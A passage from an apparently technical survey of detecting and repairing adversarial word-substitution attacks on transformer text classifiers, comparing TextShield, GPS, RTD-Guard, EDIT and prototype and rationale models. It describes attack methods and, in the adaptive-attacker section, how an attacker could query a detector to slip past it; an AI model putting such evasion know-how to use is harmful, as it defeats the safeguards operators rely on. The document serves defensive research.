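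The WDR scores are among the easiest evidence to explain. An operator can read "without this word, the review would be negative" and check it by running the classifier again. But the last stage is as hard to summarise as the boosted trees in *Alert-ME*. Tracing one decision can mean answering 87 questions, three for each of 29 trees, and Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which patterns the model uses.

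Mosca and colleagues computed Shapley values for the detector itself. The first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence, and negative scores pointed towards an attack. This suggests a rule anyone could apply: flag a text if removing any single word changes its label. They don't report how well this rule would work alone. It would probably catch many attacks on long reviews and raise too many false alarms on short ones.

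### Four gradients and a corrector

A detector that only flags attacks does not recover the correct label. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, therefore combined a detector with a repair step. They motivate the approach with a short derivation showing that if an attacker follows the gradient, the embeddings of the words with the largest gradients move furthest. The derivation assumes continuous embeddings and a gradient-guided attack, so it is only suggestive for attacks such as PWWS that choose words in other ways.

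TextShield computes four versions of the gradient for every word:

- the plain gradient
- guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients
- layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers by comparison with a neutral input
- integrated gradients

Each of the four sets of scores goes to its own recurrent network, and a small network combines their outputs into one prediction. For each test, Shen and colleagues trained the detector on attacks other than the one being tested. With BERT as the target, its F1 scores ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% over twelve combinations of dataset and attack, and averaged 3.7 points above the best competing detector. The scores fell to 76.9–81.4% against attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

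If the detector raises an alarm, the corrector marks every word whose plain gradient score R satisfies

R > β · (R_max − R_min) + R_min

and replaces it with its most frequent synonym. Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest scores in the text, and β = 0.4 worked best. (The paper's appendix describes β as if larger values marked more words, but under this formula they mark fewer.) Suppose the scores in the restaurant review run from 0.1 for "the" to 0.9 for "first-class". The cut-off is then 0.42, so the corrector replaces "first-class" and leaves "Chips", with 0.3, alone.

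The cut-off depends on the text's own scores, so the highest-scoring word always exceeds it when β is below 1. If the detector mistakes an ordinary text for an attack, the text's most important word may therefore be replaced.

The table compares TextShield with SEM's synonym codes and with FGWS, using BERT as the target model. Shen and colleagues added their own corrector to FGWS so that it could also produce labels.

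| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, PWWS | AG News, clean | AG News, PWWS | Yahoo! Answers, clean | Yahoo! Answers, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 40.7% | 94.6% | 68.0% | 77.7% | 34.3% |
| FGWS with corrector | 88.7% | 80.9% | 93.5% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 57.6% |
| SEM | 89.5% | 88.4% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 76.2% | 66.8% |
| TextShield | 88.3% | 88.6% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 69.0% |

TextShield clearly beats FGWS, but its lead over SEM is small. Across the four attacks in the main experiment, TextShield was 0.2 to 3.7 points more accurate than SEM on attacked texts. SEM was slightly more accurate on clean texts, and its rule is a table that a person can print.

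Gradients seem to be a good way to choose which words to repair. When Shen and colleagues made the corrector replace rare words instead, accuracy under attack fell by 7.3 to 10.6 points. The corrector is also the interpretable part of TextShield, because anyone with the gradients can check which words exceed the cut-off and what replaced them. The detector, which decides whether the corrector runs, consists of four recurrent networks, and nobody can tell from them why it made a given decision.

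Tuck and Verma group *Can Interpretability of Deep Learning Models Detect Textual Adversarial Distribution?* (Alhazmi, Aljubairy and colleagues, 2025) with detectors based on attribution signals, another name for word-importance scores. Sabir and colleagues' system also feeds importance scores to a trained detector.

### How far the embedding moves

GPS, the detector that Tuck and Verma presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measures a word's effect on the text's internal representation instead of its effect on the label. It works as follows:

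1. Average the last-layer numbers of all the tokens to get one embedding e for the text.
2. Rank the words by importance and take the top 20.
3. Mask each of these words in turn and compute the new embedding e_k.
4. Record the sensitivity s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k), which is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction and grows as it turns away.
5. Put the sensitivities and importance scores in the order of the text, with zeros for the other words, and pass them to a recurrent network.

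In one example, an attack changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" gave a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original. In the attacked version, "film" and "severely" scored 0.010 and 0.012.

The example suggests that altered words stand out from their neighbours, which is how Tuck and Verma describe the method, but their averages support a different conclusion. They ran 18 experiments, covering three datasets, three attacks and two transformers, with four ways of choosing the words to mask.

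| How GPS chooses the 20 words | Mean sensitivity, clean | Mean sensitivity, attacked | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Grad-SAM (gradients combined with attention) | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| At random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

Masking a random word moves the embedding of an attacked text almost twice as far as that of a clean one. The median IMDB film review has 161 words, and most words chosen at random from a review of that length will be ones the attacker never changed. The instability therefore seems to belong to the whole text, and Tuck and Verma likewise call it an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. A high sensitivity for a particular word does not show that the attacker changed that word.

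Choosing words by gradient still makes detection more accurate. The next table averages results over the six combinations of dataset and model. The sharpness detector measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises around a text. Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield from its description because they could not find official code.

| Detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
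| GPS, random words | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| GPS, attention rollout | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| GPS, gradients | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% |
| TextShield | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Sharpness | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.9% |

Choosing words by gradient instead of at random adds about ten points or more for every attack. But the gradient version also gives the network each word's gradient score, while the random version gives every chosen word a score of 1. The gain could therefore come from masking better words, from the information in the scores, or from both. Masking random words but keeping their real gradient scores would separate the two explanations.

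Tuck and Verma tested more directly whether finding the altered words helps detection. They scored each ranking by how near the top it placed these words, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and detection accuracy. The correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDB, which was not statistically significant. When the results were grouped by attack, it was 0.66 for BERT-Attack, 0.52 for TextFooler and −0.10 for DeepWordBug. Each figure comes from 24 results and only four ranking methods, so the high correlations may largely reflect that gradients did well on both measures.

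The IMDB result matters for transparency because, if a detector can be accurate without ranking the altered words highly, the words it highlights may have little to do with its verdict. The operator would then receive a correct warning but see the wrong words as evidence for it.

GPS generally keeps working on datasets and attacks it wasn't trained on. It had an F1 of 0.878 when trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB. The exception is a detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, which scored 0.943 on the same attack but 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word replacements, about the same as flagging every text. A detector trained on TextFooler scored 0.839 on BERT-Attack, so the choice of training attacks matters even though GPS is meant to work against any attack.

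A reader can see which words GPS masked and how far masking each one moved the embedding, but learns much less from "the embedding turned by 0.028" than from "the label changed". The last stage is a recurrent network with 257,154 parameters. Tuck and Verma note that a simple linear model could take the same inputs, but the accuracies they report come from the network.

### Words that look out of place

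Zhu and colleagues used part of ELECTRA, a language model trained with two networks, to find the words that RTD-Guard hides. One network fills gaps in a sentence with plausible words, and the other, called the discriminator, learns to spot which words are replacements. Spotting these replacements is similar enough to spotting an attacker's synonyms that they used the discriminator without further training, so they needed no examples of attacked texts.

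If c is the label of the text x, and x^m is the same text with the five most suspicious tokens masked, RTD-Guard flags x when

(P(c|x) − P(c|x^m))² > 0.09

which means a change in confidence of more than 30 percentage points. In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" in a technology news item to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier labelled it world news with 54% confidence. After masking, it gave "technology" 96%, so "world news" had at most 4%. The change is at least 50 points, and the text is flagged.

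Zhu and colleagues argue that masking words that look out of place works better than masking the most important words, because the most important words are often the attacker's in an attacked text but carry the meaning in a clean one. Masking several of them in a clean text can therefore change the label and cause a false alarm. The words that look out of place in a clean text tend to be names and rare terms, and masking those usually does little harm.

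The RTD-Guard paper compares its method with GradMask, which masks the words with the largest gradients and then applies the same kind of check. GradMask's F1 dropped when it masked more words, mainly because of false alarms, while RTD-Guard's stayed stable or improved. The table gives recall at a 10% false alarm rate, averaged over three datasets and four attacks, and the time needed to check 2,444 news items.

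| Detector | How it finds suspicious words | How it decides | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Word counts | One threshold | 77.1% | 78 s |
| GradMask | Gradients | One threshold | 95.1% | 168 s |
| WDR | Removes each word in turn | Boosted trees | 95.8% | 384 s |
| RTD-Guard | Trained discriminator | One threshold | 98.4% | 35 s |

GradMask and WDR both start from the wrong label and still catch about 95% of the attacks, which weakens the objection that a wrong label spoils importance rankings. GradMask's single threshold did almost as well as WDR's boosted trees, which suggests that an importance-based detector doesn't need an unreadable last stage. However, GradMask masked only one or two words, and Zhu and colleagues chose whichever number worked best on each attack.

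As with FGWS, an operator can see which words RTD-Guard flagged and check the change in confidence. However, the discriminator that selects them has 335 million parameters and provides no explanation for the selection. A version with 14 million parameters is no easier to interpret, though it still detected 90.9% of BAE attacks on AG News, compared with 98.1% for the larger one.

The list of masked words can also be a poor guide to which words the attacker changed. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, the attacker changed eleven words, including "medal" to "decorating" and "Wednesday" to "Domingos". RTD-Guard masked all or part of five of them, which was enough to restore the label "sports", but left "decorating" in place. In another news item, it masked pieces of a garbled apostrophe along with the altered words.

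The defence masks five tokens in clean texts too. If these are often names and rare terms, false alarms will be most likely where the label depends on a name, and the operator will see that name flagged as suspicious. Dialect words probably carry the same risk. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the discriminator works only for the language it was trained on, so an operator can't rely on its choices when a message mixes English with another language.

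## A system that detects, repairs and reports

TextShield uses word importance to repair a text as well as to flag it. IT-DT, which Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba introduced in 2023, does the same, but also calls in a human analyst when a repair fails and logs what it did. In October 2025, the same three researchers and Gao published a revised version, EDIT (Explainability-driven Detection, Identification, and Transformation), in the paper *Alert-ME*.

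Sabir and colleagues tested EDIT on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with four datasets (IMDB, AG News, Yelp and SST-2) and seven attacks. The 2023 tests left only A2T out of training. The 2025 tests are harder because they leave out TextFooler, TextBugger, TF-adj and A2T. In those tests, EDIT learns from 1,000 clean texts and 1,000 altered by BAE, DeepWordBug or PWWS.

### Turning a text into statistics

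EDIT starts with two maps of how the classifier used each word. Every layer of a transformer applies attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel parts is called a head. Let A be the attention weights in one head and ∇A the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to them. The maps are

A_map = I + Σ over layers of the average over heads of max(0, A × ∇A)

I_grad = I + Σ over layers of the average over heads of max(0, ∇A)

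where I is the identity matrix, which gives each word a starting weight of 1 for itself, and × multiplies matching entries. A word scores highly on the first map if the classifier attends to it and that attention supports the predicted label. Attention that counts against the label adds nothing. The technique comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, who designed it for transformers in general, including those that combine text with images. Sabir and colleagues call the second map "integrated gradients", but their algorithm adds up gradients over layers, not along a path from a blank embedding, so it isn't the measure of that name in TextShield.

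The restaurant review again serves as an example, with invented scores. An attacker has changed it to "The Fish N Chips are first-class", and the classifier labels it negative with 80% confidence. On the first map, "first-class" scores 0.62, while the other five words score between 0.04 and 0.12.

EDIT then computes eleven summary statistics, including the minimum, maximum, mean, median, mode, variance, skewness, kurtosis and entropy, for each of the two maps, the frequencies of the words in the training data, and the frequency of outliers in the first map. By the usual rule, a high score is an outlier if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. In the review the quartiles are 0.05 and 0.12, which puts the limit at 0.225, and "first-class" is the only outlier. It also pulls the mean up to 0.165, about twice the median of 0.08.

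A text of any length therefore becomes a short list of numbers. Unlike the Shapley signatures of Huber and colleagues, this list doesn't depend on the position of the altered word, but it also no longer shows which word was odd.

Sabir and colleagues justify these features by arguing that an attack changes a text's importance scores far more than a harmless edit would. But EDIT never has the original text for comparison, so it depends on attacked texts differing from clean texts in general. Sabir and colleagues found that they do, using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Between clean and attacked texts, d was 1.3 to 2.3 for the variance of the attention map and 1.5 to 4.4 for the gradient map. Between two sets of clean texts, it never exceeded 0.23. If the values followed bell curves, a d of 2 would let a single threshold sort 84% of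 texts correctly. The differences were smallest on SST-2, which has the shortest texts.

The gradient map separated the groups better than the attention map in 14 of 16 comparisons. This agrees with Tuck and Verma, who independently found that gradients are better than attention for identifying the altered words.

### Raising the alarm

A boosted-tree model, which Sabir and colleagues chose over four other kinds of model, uses the statistics to classify the restaurant review as adversarial or not. The table shows the results on test texts. The last column gives those for WDR, the strongest of the four earlier detectors compared.

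| Dataset | Target model | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | WDR, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 90.6% | 14.0% | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 88.1% | 16.5% | 85.8% | 83.5% |
| IMDB | BERT | 94.5% | 13.0% | 90.8% | 87.8% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 92.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.5% | 13.5% | 89.0% | 82.3% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 90.5% | 13.5% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
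| Yelp | BERT | 94.5% | 8.0% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 97.3% | 8.0% | 94.6% | 90.9% |

*Alert-ME* reports in its abstract that EDIT's balanced accuracy is 1.22 times that of four earlier methods. That figure matches a comparison with the average of the four, one of which did worse than guessing on SST-2. Compared with WDR alone, the ratio is 1.03, with EDIT averaging 89.7% and WDR 87.0%. EDIT has a clearer advantage in speed, since it extracts its features in under a tenth of a second, while WDR takes about six seconds.

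EDIT's largest lead over WDR is on the short texts of SST-2. Word frequency probably accounts for much of this lead, since a word's rarity doesn't depend on the length of the text it appears in.

EDIT's false alarm rate averages 13% on the test texts. Out of a million texts with a thousand attacks among them, it would wrongly flag about 130,000. Sabir and colleagues also report rates of 0.6% to 5%, but those come from cross-validation, in which they repeatedly trained the model on part of the training data and checked it on the rest. The test texts are a better guide to what an operator would see.

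EDIT's accuracy depended more on the kind of attack than on whether it had been trained on that attack. Its median accuracy was 95.5% on TextFooler and 94.0% on TextBugger, neither of which was in its training data, but 83.5% on BAE, which was. As with FGWS, the likely reason is that BAE's replacements are often common words. When Sabir and colleagues varied the number of attacks in the training data, the detector improved up to about four attacks and then levelled off.

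### Finding the altered words

The detector's verdict applies to the whole text, so EDIT needs a second model to find the words to repair. It takes six measurements for each word:

- its score on the attention map, along with the scores of its neighbours
- how far the classifier's confidence falls when EDIT masks the word
- how often the word occurs in clean training texts
- whether the word causes a grammatical error
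- its weight in a simple word-count classifier (logistic regression)
- whether removing it changes the label

*Alert-ME* describes the next step in two ways that don't quite fit together. In one, a trained model weighs all six measurements. In the other, EDIT scales importance and rarity to run from 0 to 1, averages the two, and flags every word above a predefined threshold, for which the paper gives no value. The second may be a remnant of the 2023 version, which located words by thresholds. It is also much the easier to read. With a threshold of 0.6 and invented rarity scores, it would treat the restaurant review like this:

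| Word | Importance | Rarity | Average | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | No |
| Fish | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.32 | No |
| N | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | No |
| Chips | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | No |
| are | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |
| first-class | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |

If the attacker had used "fine", with an importance of 1.00 and a rarity of 0.10, the average would have been 0.55 and the system would have missed it.

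EDIT is weakest at identifying which words were altered. Its balanced accuracy at this stage, averaged over the eight combinations of dataset and model, was 71%, compared with 66% using rarity alone, 65% using importance alone and 62% using the drop in confidence alone. It still missed 39% of the altered words and flagged 19% of the untouched ones. On TF-adj, which it had not trained on, its median accuracy was 56.1%, not far above guessing.

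These error rates matter more in long texts. Suppose an attacker changes ten words of a 161-word film review. At the rates Sabir and colleagues report for BERT on IMDB, EDIT would find about six of the changed words and also flag about 40 unaltered ones, so only about one in seven flagged words would have been altered.

A second problem is that the highlighted words do not faithfully explain why the detector flagged the text. The detector used statistics about the whole text, and a separate model picked the words afterwards. The words may still be good candidates for repair.

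### Choosing a replacement

EDIT works through the flagged words, starting with the ones it is most confident about. For each word it collects ten candidates from each of three sources: synonyms in WordNet, nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings called GloVe, and BERT's own guesses for the gap. It picks the candidate with the highest total of

drop in confidence + sentence similarity + word similarity + word frequency

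where the drop is in the classifier's confidence in its current label. Invented scores for three candidates to replace "first-class" show how the sum works.

| Candidate | Drop in confidence in "negative" | Sentence similarity | Word similarity | Frequency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 3.21 |
| premium | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.33 |
| cold | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

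EDIT inserts "excellent" and runs the detector again. If the detector no longer flags the text and the label has changed, the repair is complete. Otherwise, EDIT moves on to the next flagged word. Finally, it corrects the spelling of words that don't occur in the training data, in both repaired and unflagged texts, and sends the result to the classifier for its final label.

The rule treats the current label as wrong. When EDIT wrongly flags a clean text whose label was right, it searches for words that weaken the correct label, and it counts the repair as complete only once the label has changed. That probably explains why only about 69% of the clean texts it wrongly flagged ended up with the right label.

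The repairs worked much better on real attacks. Sabir and colleagues drew up to 200 altered texts from each attack, though for SST-2 they had only 80 TF-adj texts against BERT and 61 against RoBERTa. EDIT restored the right label to 88.6% of the texts it flagged, an average of the medians for each attack. The rate was highest for DeepWordBug, at 95.9%, and lowest for BAE, at 85.0%. By dataset, it ranged from 80.5% on AG News to 96.7% on Yelp. When there are only two classes, changing a wrong label always corrects it, but a news item can move from one wrong topic to another.

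The repairs often succeed even though EDIT misses two in five altered words, because an attack stops as soon as the label flips. The altered text therefore usually sits just past the boundary between two labels, and undoing some of the changes is enough to move it back across.

The four-part score may be more complex than necessary. In a test on 160 altered texts, the full score recovered the right label for 80.0%, and the drop in confidence alone did so for 79.4%, a difference of one text. The other three parts did slightly worse on their own, at 76 to 78%. An operator could use only the drop in confidence and would have less to explain.

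### When EDIT calls a person

EDIT alerts an analyst if it finds no acceptable replacement. It also does so if it has tried all the flagged words and either the detector still flags the text or the label hasn't changed. (The overview in *Alert-ME* requires both of these failures, but the detailed description and the printed algorithm require only one.) If "excellent" had left the restaurant review's label at "negative", and no other repair had worked, an analyst would have received the review with a message that EDIT couldn't convert it.

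These alerts affect the headline accuracy, which counts a text as a success if

the final label is right, or the final label is wrong and EDIT alerted an analyst

EDIT averaged 89% when texts sent to a human analyst were counted as correct, and 84% when only correct labels were counted. The higher figure depends on the analyst always being right, which nobody tested. Scored that way, a system that sent every text to an analyst would get 100%.

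Sabir and colleagues also report a stricter score, which penalises needless alerts. It is the share of flagged texts for which EDIT either repaired the label and raised no alert, or failed to repair it and raised one. The average was 87.5%. The same system without any alerts would have scored 88.6%, the average repair rate, because it would have been right whenever the repair succeeded. Both numbers are averages of medians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that EDIT alerted analysts to successful repairs about as often as to failed ones.

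The conclusion of *Alert-ME* gives a median MCC of 0.846 for detection, 91% for repairs, 89% for alerts and 92.98% overall. These figures don't match the results in the body of the paper, where the MCC on test texts averages 0.80, and they probably date from the 2023 version.

A separate 2025 experiment measured the analysts' workload. It used BERT, with 500 clean texts and 500 texts altered by TextFooler from each of two datasets. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of texts.

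| Texts (500 each) | Flagged | Sent to an analyst | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, clean | 51 | 1 | 456 |
| IMDB, attacked | 412 | 0 | 477 |
| AG News, clean | 20 | 2 | 480 |
| AG News, attacked | 455 | 4 | 450 |

Sabir and colleagues rightly take the small number of alerts as evidence of a low burden on analysts. But EDIT mislabelled 73 of the 1,000 attacked texts and raised only four alerts, so analysts were not alerted to at least 69 of the errors. Human review therefore adds almost nothing to accuracy here. In the main experiment, which used more attacks and also tested RoBERTa, alerts covered about 5% of all texts, or nearly a third of those that ended up with a wrong label.

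In the IMDB row for attacked texts, EDIT flagged 412 texts, yet 477 received the right label, so at least 65 were labelled correctly without a repair. The final spelling correction may have restored the right label, or some of the attacks may never have caused a misclassification.

Analysts' workload is also low only if EDIT tries to repair flagged texts first. Detecting and repairing a text took 6.9 seconds on average and up to 26 seconds, so Sabir and colleagues propose a faster mode for live chats and phishing filters. This mode skips the repairs and sends every flagged text to an analyst within one or two seconds. On the clean IMDB reviews, it would have sent analysts 51 needless alerts instead of one.

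### What the analyst receives

Each log contains the flagged text, the suspicious words, the proposed replacements, the labels and confidence before and after the repair, the two maps as heatmaps, and a message about the outcome. Sabir and colleagues expect the analyst to dismiss the alert, accept the repair or pass the case on for closer study. The logs in the experiments also included the true label, which a working service would not have.

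For the restaurant review, a log might show that the system flagged the text as adversarial, replaced the suspicious word "first-class" with "excellent", changed the label from negative (80%) to positive (96%), and did not need a human. An analyst could check that in a few seconds.

The sample log in *Alert-ME* is much harder to use. It covers a long film review that an attacker had filled with odd words such as "poltergeists" and "dimwit". EDIT listed more than 40 suspicious entries, including several repeats of the actors' names, Costner and Kutcher. It replaced "sea" with "ocean" in a phrase about a sea rescue, although "sea" was surely the reviewer's own word. It also changed "The problem is he comes off as kid" to "the serious is he comes off as kid", and "dimwit" to "plainspoken". The classifier's label changed, its confidence rose from 82% to 99.6%, and EDIT logged a successful conversion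 without alerting anyone.

An analyst can see from this log exactly what EDIT changed, which is more than adversarial training or TMD would show. But the changes make little sense as corrections. They work by shifting the classifier's output and don't recover what the reviewer wrote, so anyone who took the repaired text for the original would be misled.

To assess the quality of the repaired texts, Sabir and colleagues automatically compared whole sentences with the originals and found a median similarity above 0.8. GPT-4o rated preservation of meaning and grammar at about 3 to 4 out of 5, and fluency slightly lower. Two of the researchers checked ten of these ratings by hand. These middling ratings fit the sample log better than the similarity score does, since such a score can stay high when a few words in a long review turn to nonsense.

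Sabir and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not thoroughly evaluated how useful the logs are to analysts, and they still left this to future work in the 2025 revision. The sample log suggests that such a study should first examine whether analysts can pick out the real changes from a list in which most entries may be false.

### Attackers who adapt

The 2025 revision adds a test against an attacker who knows how EDIT works. Sabir and colleagues modified TextFooler, PWWS and BAE so that they accept a word swap only if it leaves the classifier's attention and gradients nearly unchanged. For an original text x and an altered text x′, the modified attack computes

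d(x, x′) = 0.6 × (1 − cos(a, a′)) + 0.4 × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where a and g are the attention and gradient scores of the original, a′ and g′ are those of the altered text, and cos is 1 for two lists of scores that point in the same direction. The attack rejects any swap for which d reaches a limit τ, which Sabir and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 0.5.

With this restriction, the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection was often below 14% and fell to zero at the strictest limits. Swaps usually could not change the label without also disturbing the maps. For example, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on up to 92% of IMDB reviews, but EDIT caught at least 89% of those attacks.

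The result is encouraging, but this attacker is not strong. Without the restriction, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa and escaped detection on 36% of AG News texts, more than the adaptive versions usually managed. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can ignore what they know. The modified attacks also never query EDIT's detector. They keep the maps close to those of the original text, although evading detection only requires statistics within the normal range for clean texts. A more capable attacker would submit each candidate to the boosted trees and keep whichever swap lowered their score, or would favour common words.

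Sabir and colleagues also tested attacks prepared on a different model from the one EDIT protects. On AG News, 42% of the BAE texts prepared against BERT also fooled RoBERTa, and 28% of those prepared against RoBERTa fooled BERT. After detection, these rates fell to 6% and 3%. For PWWS and TextFooler, the rates after detection were between 1% and 4%. This kind of attacker is probably more typical than one with full knowledge of the defence, since someone who attacks a commercial filter often has to practise on a public model first.

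## Making the classifier itself readable

EDIT and the detectors before it do not change the target model and, at best, explain what happened to the text before it reached the model. Another approach is to build a classifier whose steps a person can follow, so that the rule that labels a text is also the defence. The simplest such classifier gives each word one weight and adds up the weights, but ignores context. Newer designs keep a transformer and route its answer through a step that people can inspect, such as a comparison with stored examples, a short selection of words or a list of named concepts.

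A narrow step like this might also make the classifier harder to fool, because changing a word affects the result only if it changes what the step passes on. But an attacker who can mislead that step controls everything after it.

### Comparing a text with stored examples

A prototype network labels a text by its distance from a set of learned reference points, called prototypes. A language model E turns the text x into an embedding, the network measures the distance d from this embedding to each of Q prototypes P₁ to P_Q, and the score of class c is

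s_c(x) = Σ over k of w_ck · d(E(x), P_k)

There is one weight w_ck for each pair of class and prototype, few enough to print.

Suppose a network for restaurant reviews has two prototypes, one near enthusiastic reviews and one near complaints. To score the positive class, it multiplies the distances to these prototypes by −1 and 1 and adds the results. For the negative class, the weights are 1 and −1. "The Fish N Chips are excellent" lies 0.4 from the first prototype and 1.6 from the second, so it scores 1.2 for positive and −1.2 for negative, which gives a 92% probability of positive. If replacing "excellent" with "first-class" changes the distances to 0.9 and 1.2, the probability falls to 65% and the label stays positive. If the distances become 1.1 and 1.0 instead, the probability falls to 45% and the attack succeeds.

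Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, start from random prototypes and train them together with the last layer of the language model. They minimise

L = L_ce + λ_c L_c + λ_i L_i − λ_s L_s

where the λs set how much each term counts.

- L_ce is the usual classification loss.
- L_c = (1/N) Σ_j min_k d(P_k, E(x_j)) is the average distance from each of the N training texts to its nearest prototype. Reducing it pulls the texts into clusters.
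- L_i = (1/Q) Σ_k min_j d(P_k, E(x_j)) is the average distance from each prototype to its nearest training text. Reducing it keeps every prototype close to a real text, which a person can read in its place.
- L_s is the average distance between two prototypes. The minus sign pushes them apart, so that they don't duplicate each other.

In one of their examples, the network had to sort Wikipedia articles from the DBPedia dataset into nine classes, including "agent" (people and organisations) and "place". TextFooler altered an article about Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century Welsh saint, so that it called him a street, and the network labelled him a place. An analyst can see the change in the two prototypes that counted most for each text. For the original, both were associated with agents. For the altered text, both were associated with places, and one was close to training articles about a military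 air station in Okinawa and a Turkish seaside resort.

An analyst can see from this that the network classified the saint as a location. The prototypes don't show that "street" caused the error, because the distances come from the embedding of the whole text. The explanation may also add little to the label. Sourati and colleagues observed that their prototypes mostly followed the class labels, and "this resembles other places" is not much more informative than "place".

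### Are prototype networks harder to fool?

Sourati and colleagues expected prototype-based classifiers to offer some protection because prototypes act as the centres of their classes, while an ordinary classifier's boundary may lie close to some texts. They tested this with BART, ELECTRA and a small version of BERT, using the attacks BAE, TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug and PWWS. Each ordinary classifier used the same language model as its prototype version, with the same layers frozen during training.

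In the first test, the attacks directly targeted each classifier. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged here over the five attacks and three language models.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 59.2% | 38.8% | 49.1% |
| DBPedia | 37.2% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| IMDB | 82.4% | 53.7% | 67.6% |

The middle column overstates the benefit of prototypes, because Sourati and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, the distance measure and the three λs, which allows 270 combinations, and reported the settings that gave the highest robustness. The last column is a fairer guide to what a developer would get without such a search. Even there, the prototype version did better in 44 of the 45 comparisons and tied in the other.

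In the second test, which used texts that had already fooled three other models, the gain mostly disappeared when results were averaged over all settings. Prototypes then improved accuracy in only 31% of comparisons, compared with 94% with the best settings, and some losses were large. On IMDB reviews altered by PWWS, for example, ordinary ELECTRA scored 94.6% and the average prototype version scored 79.9%.

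Some settings probably produced poor classifiers, which would explain why the two tests disagree. The attack success rate excludes texts that a model got wrong before the attack, whereas accuracy on a fixed set of altered texts counts every error. On 148 altered film-review extracts from AdvGLUE, a benchmark filtered partly by people, the average prototype version still beat the ordinary classifier by 5 to 12 points, depending on the language model.

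The number of prototypes and the value of λ_c mattered most. Networks were easy to fool if they had only two prototypes or a high λ_c, which packs the texts tightly around their prototypes. Tight clusters should make prototypes more representative and therefore easier to interpret, so a developer may have to choose between a clearer explanation and better protection. Raising λ_i, the term that keeps prototypes near real texts, did not make networks easier to fool.

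On clean text, the prototype versions stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary classifiers on all three datasets in the table. On SST-2, however, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.0% with BART and from 83.9% to 77.8% with BERT, but rose from 87.6% to 98.5% with ELECTRA. The ELECTRA gain is too large to attribute to a new final step without further tests.

Adversarial training protected better than prototypes in 71% of comparisons on the fixed set, but it had extra training data. Sourati and colleagues present prototypes as the less demanding option for developers who lack such data.

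### Choosing the words first

A rationale model works in two stages. A selector R marks each word or sentence of the text with a 1 or a 0, and a predictor C labels the text from the marked parts alone:

z = R(x), ŷ = C(z ⊙ x)

where ⊙ blanks out everything marked 0. For the restaurant review, the selector might pass on only "excellent". The selected words are called the rationale.

The selected words are better evidence of what affected the output than EDIT's highlights, which a separate model produces after the detector has run. In a rationale model, the predictor receives only the selected words, so the others can affect the label only by influencing the selection. But the selector is a neural network, so a person can't read why it selected one word and not another.

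In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) asked whether the selector can shield the predictor from an attack. Their main model learns from labels alone, without anyone marking the right words. Its training minimises

E[−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β · KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards selections that lead to the correct label. The second keeps the rationale short by penalising the selector for deviating from a preset pattern p(z), which marks only a small share of the text.

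Chen and colleagues tested attacks that add a sentence rather than replace words, because a selector can only leave text out. If an attacker replaces "excellent" with "first-class" in a review that contains no other opinion, the selector has to pass "first-class" on. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a selector handles the word swaps that most text defences are built to stop.

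Adding random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only one or two points. The harmful additions resembled the text or the question, such as "The tea looks horrible" added to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. The table compares the rationale model with a BERT model that reads the full text. Scores are accuracy, except on SQuAD, where they are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

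| Task | Full text, clean | Full text, attacked | Rationale, clean | Rationale, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews (appearance) | 93.8% | 59.5% | 93.8% | 88.0% |
| Hotel reviews (cleanliness) | 99.5% | 79.3% | 94.0% | 59.3% |
| FEVER (does a passage support a claim?) | 90.7% | 77.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| MultiRC (is an answer right?) | 70.7% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 87.2% | 59.1% | 77.1% | 56.5% |

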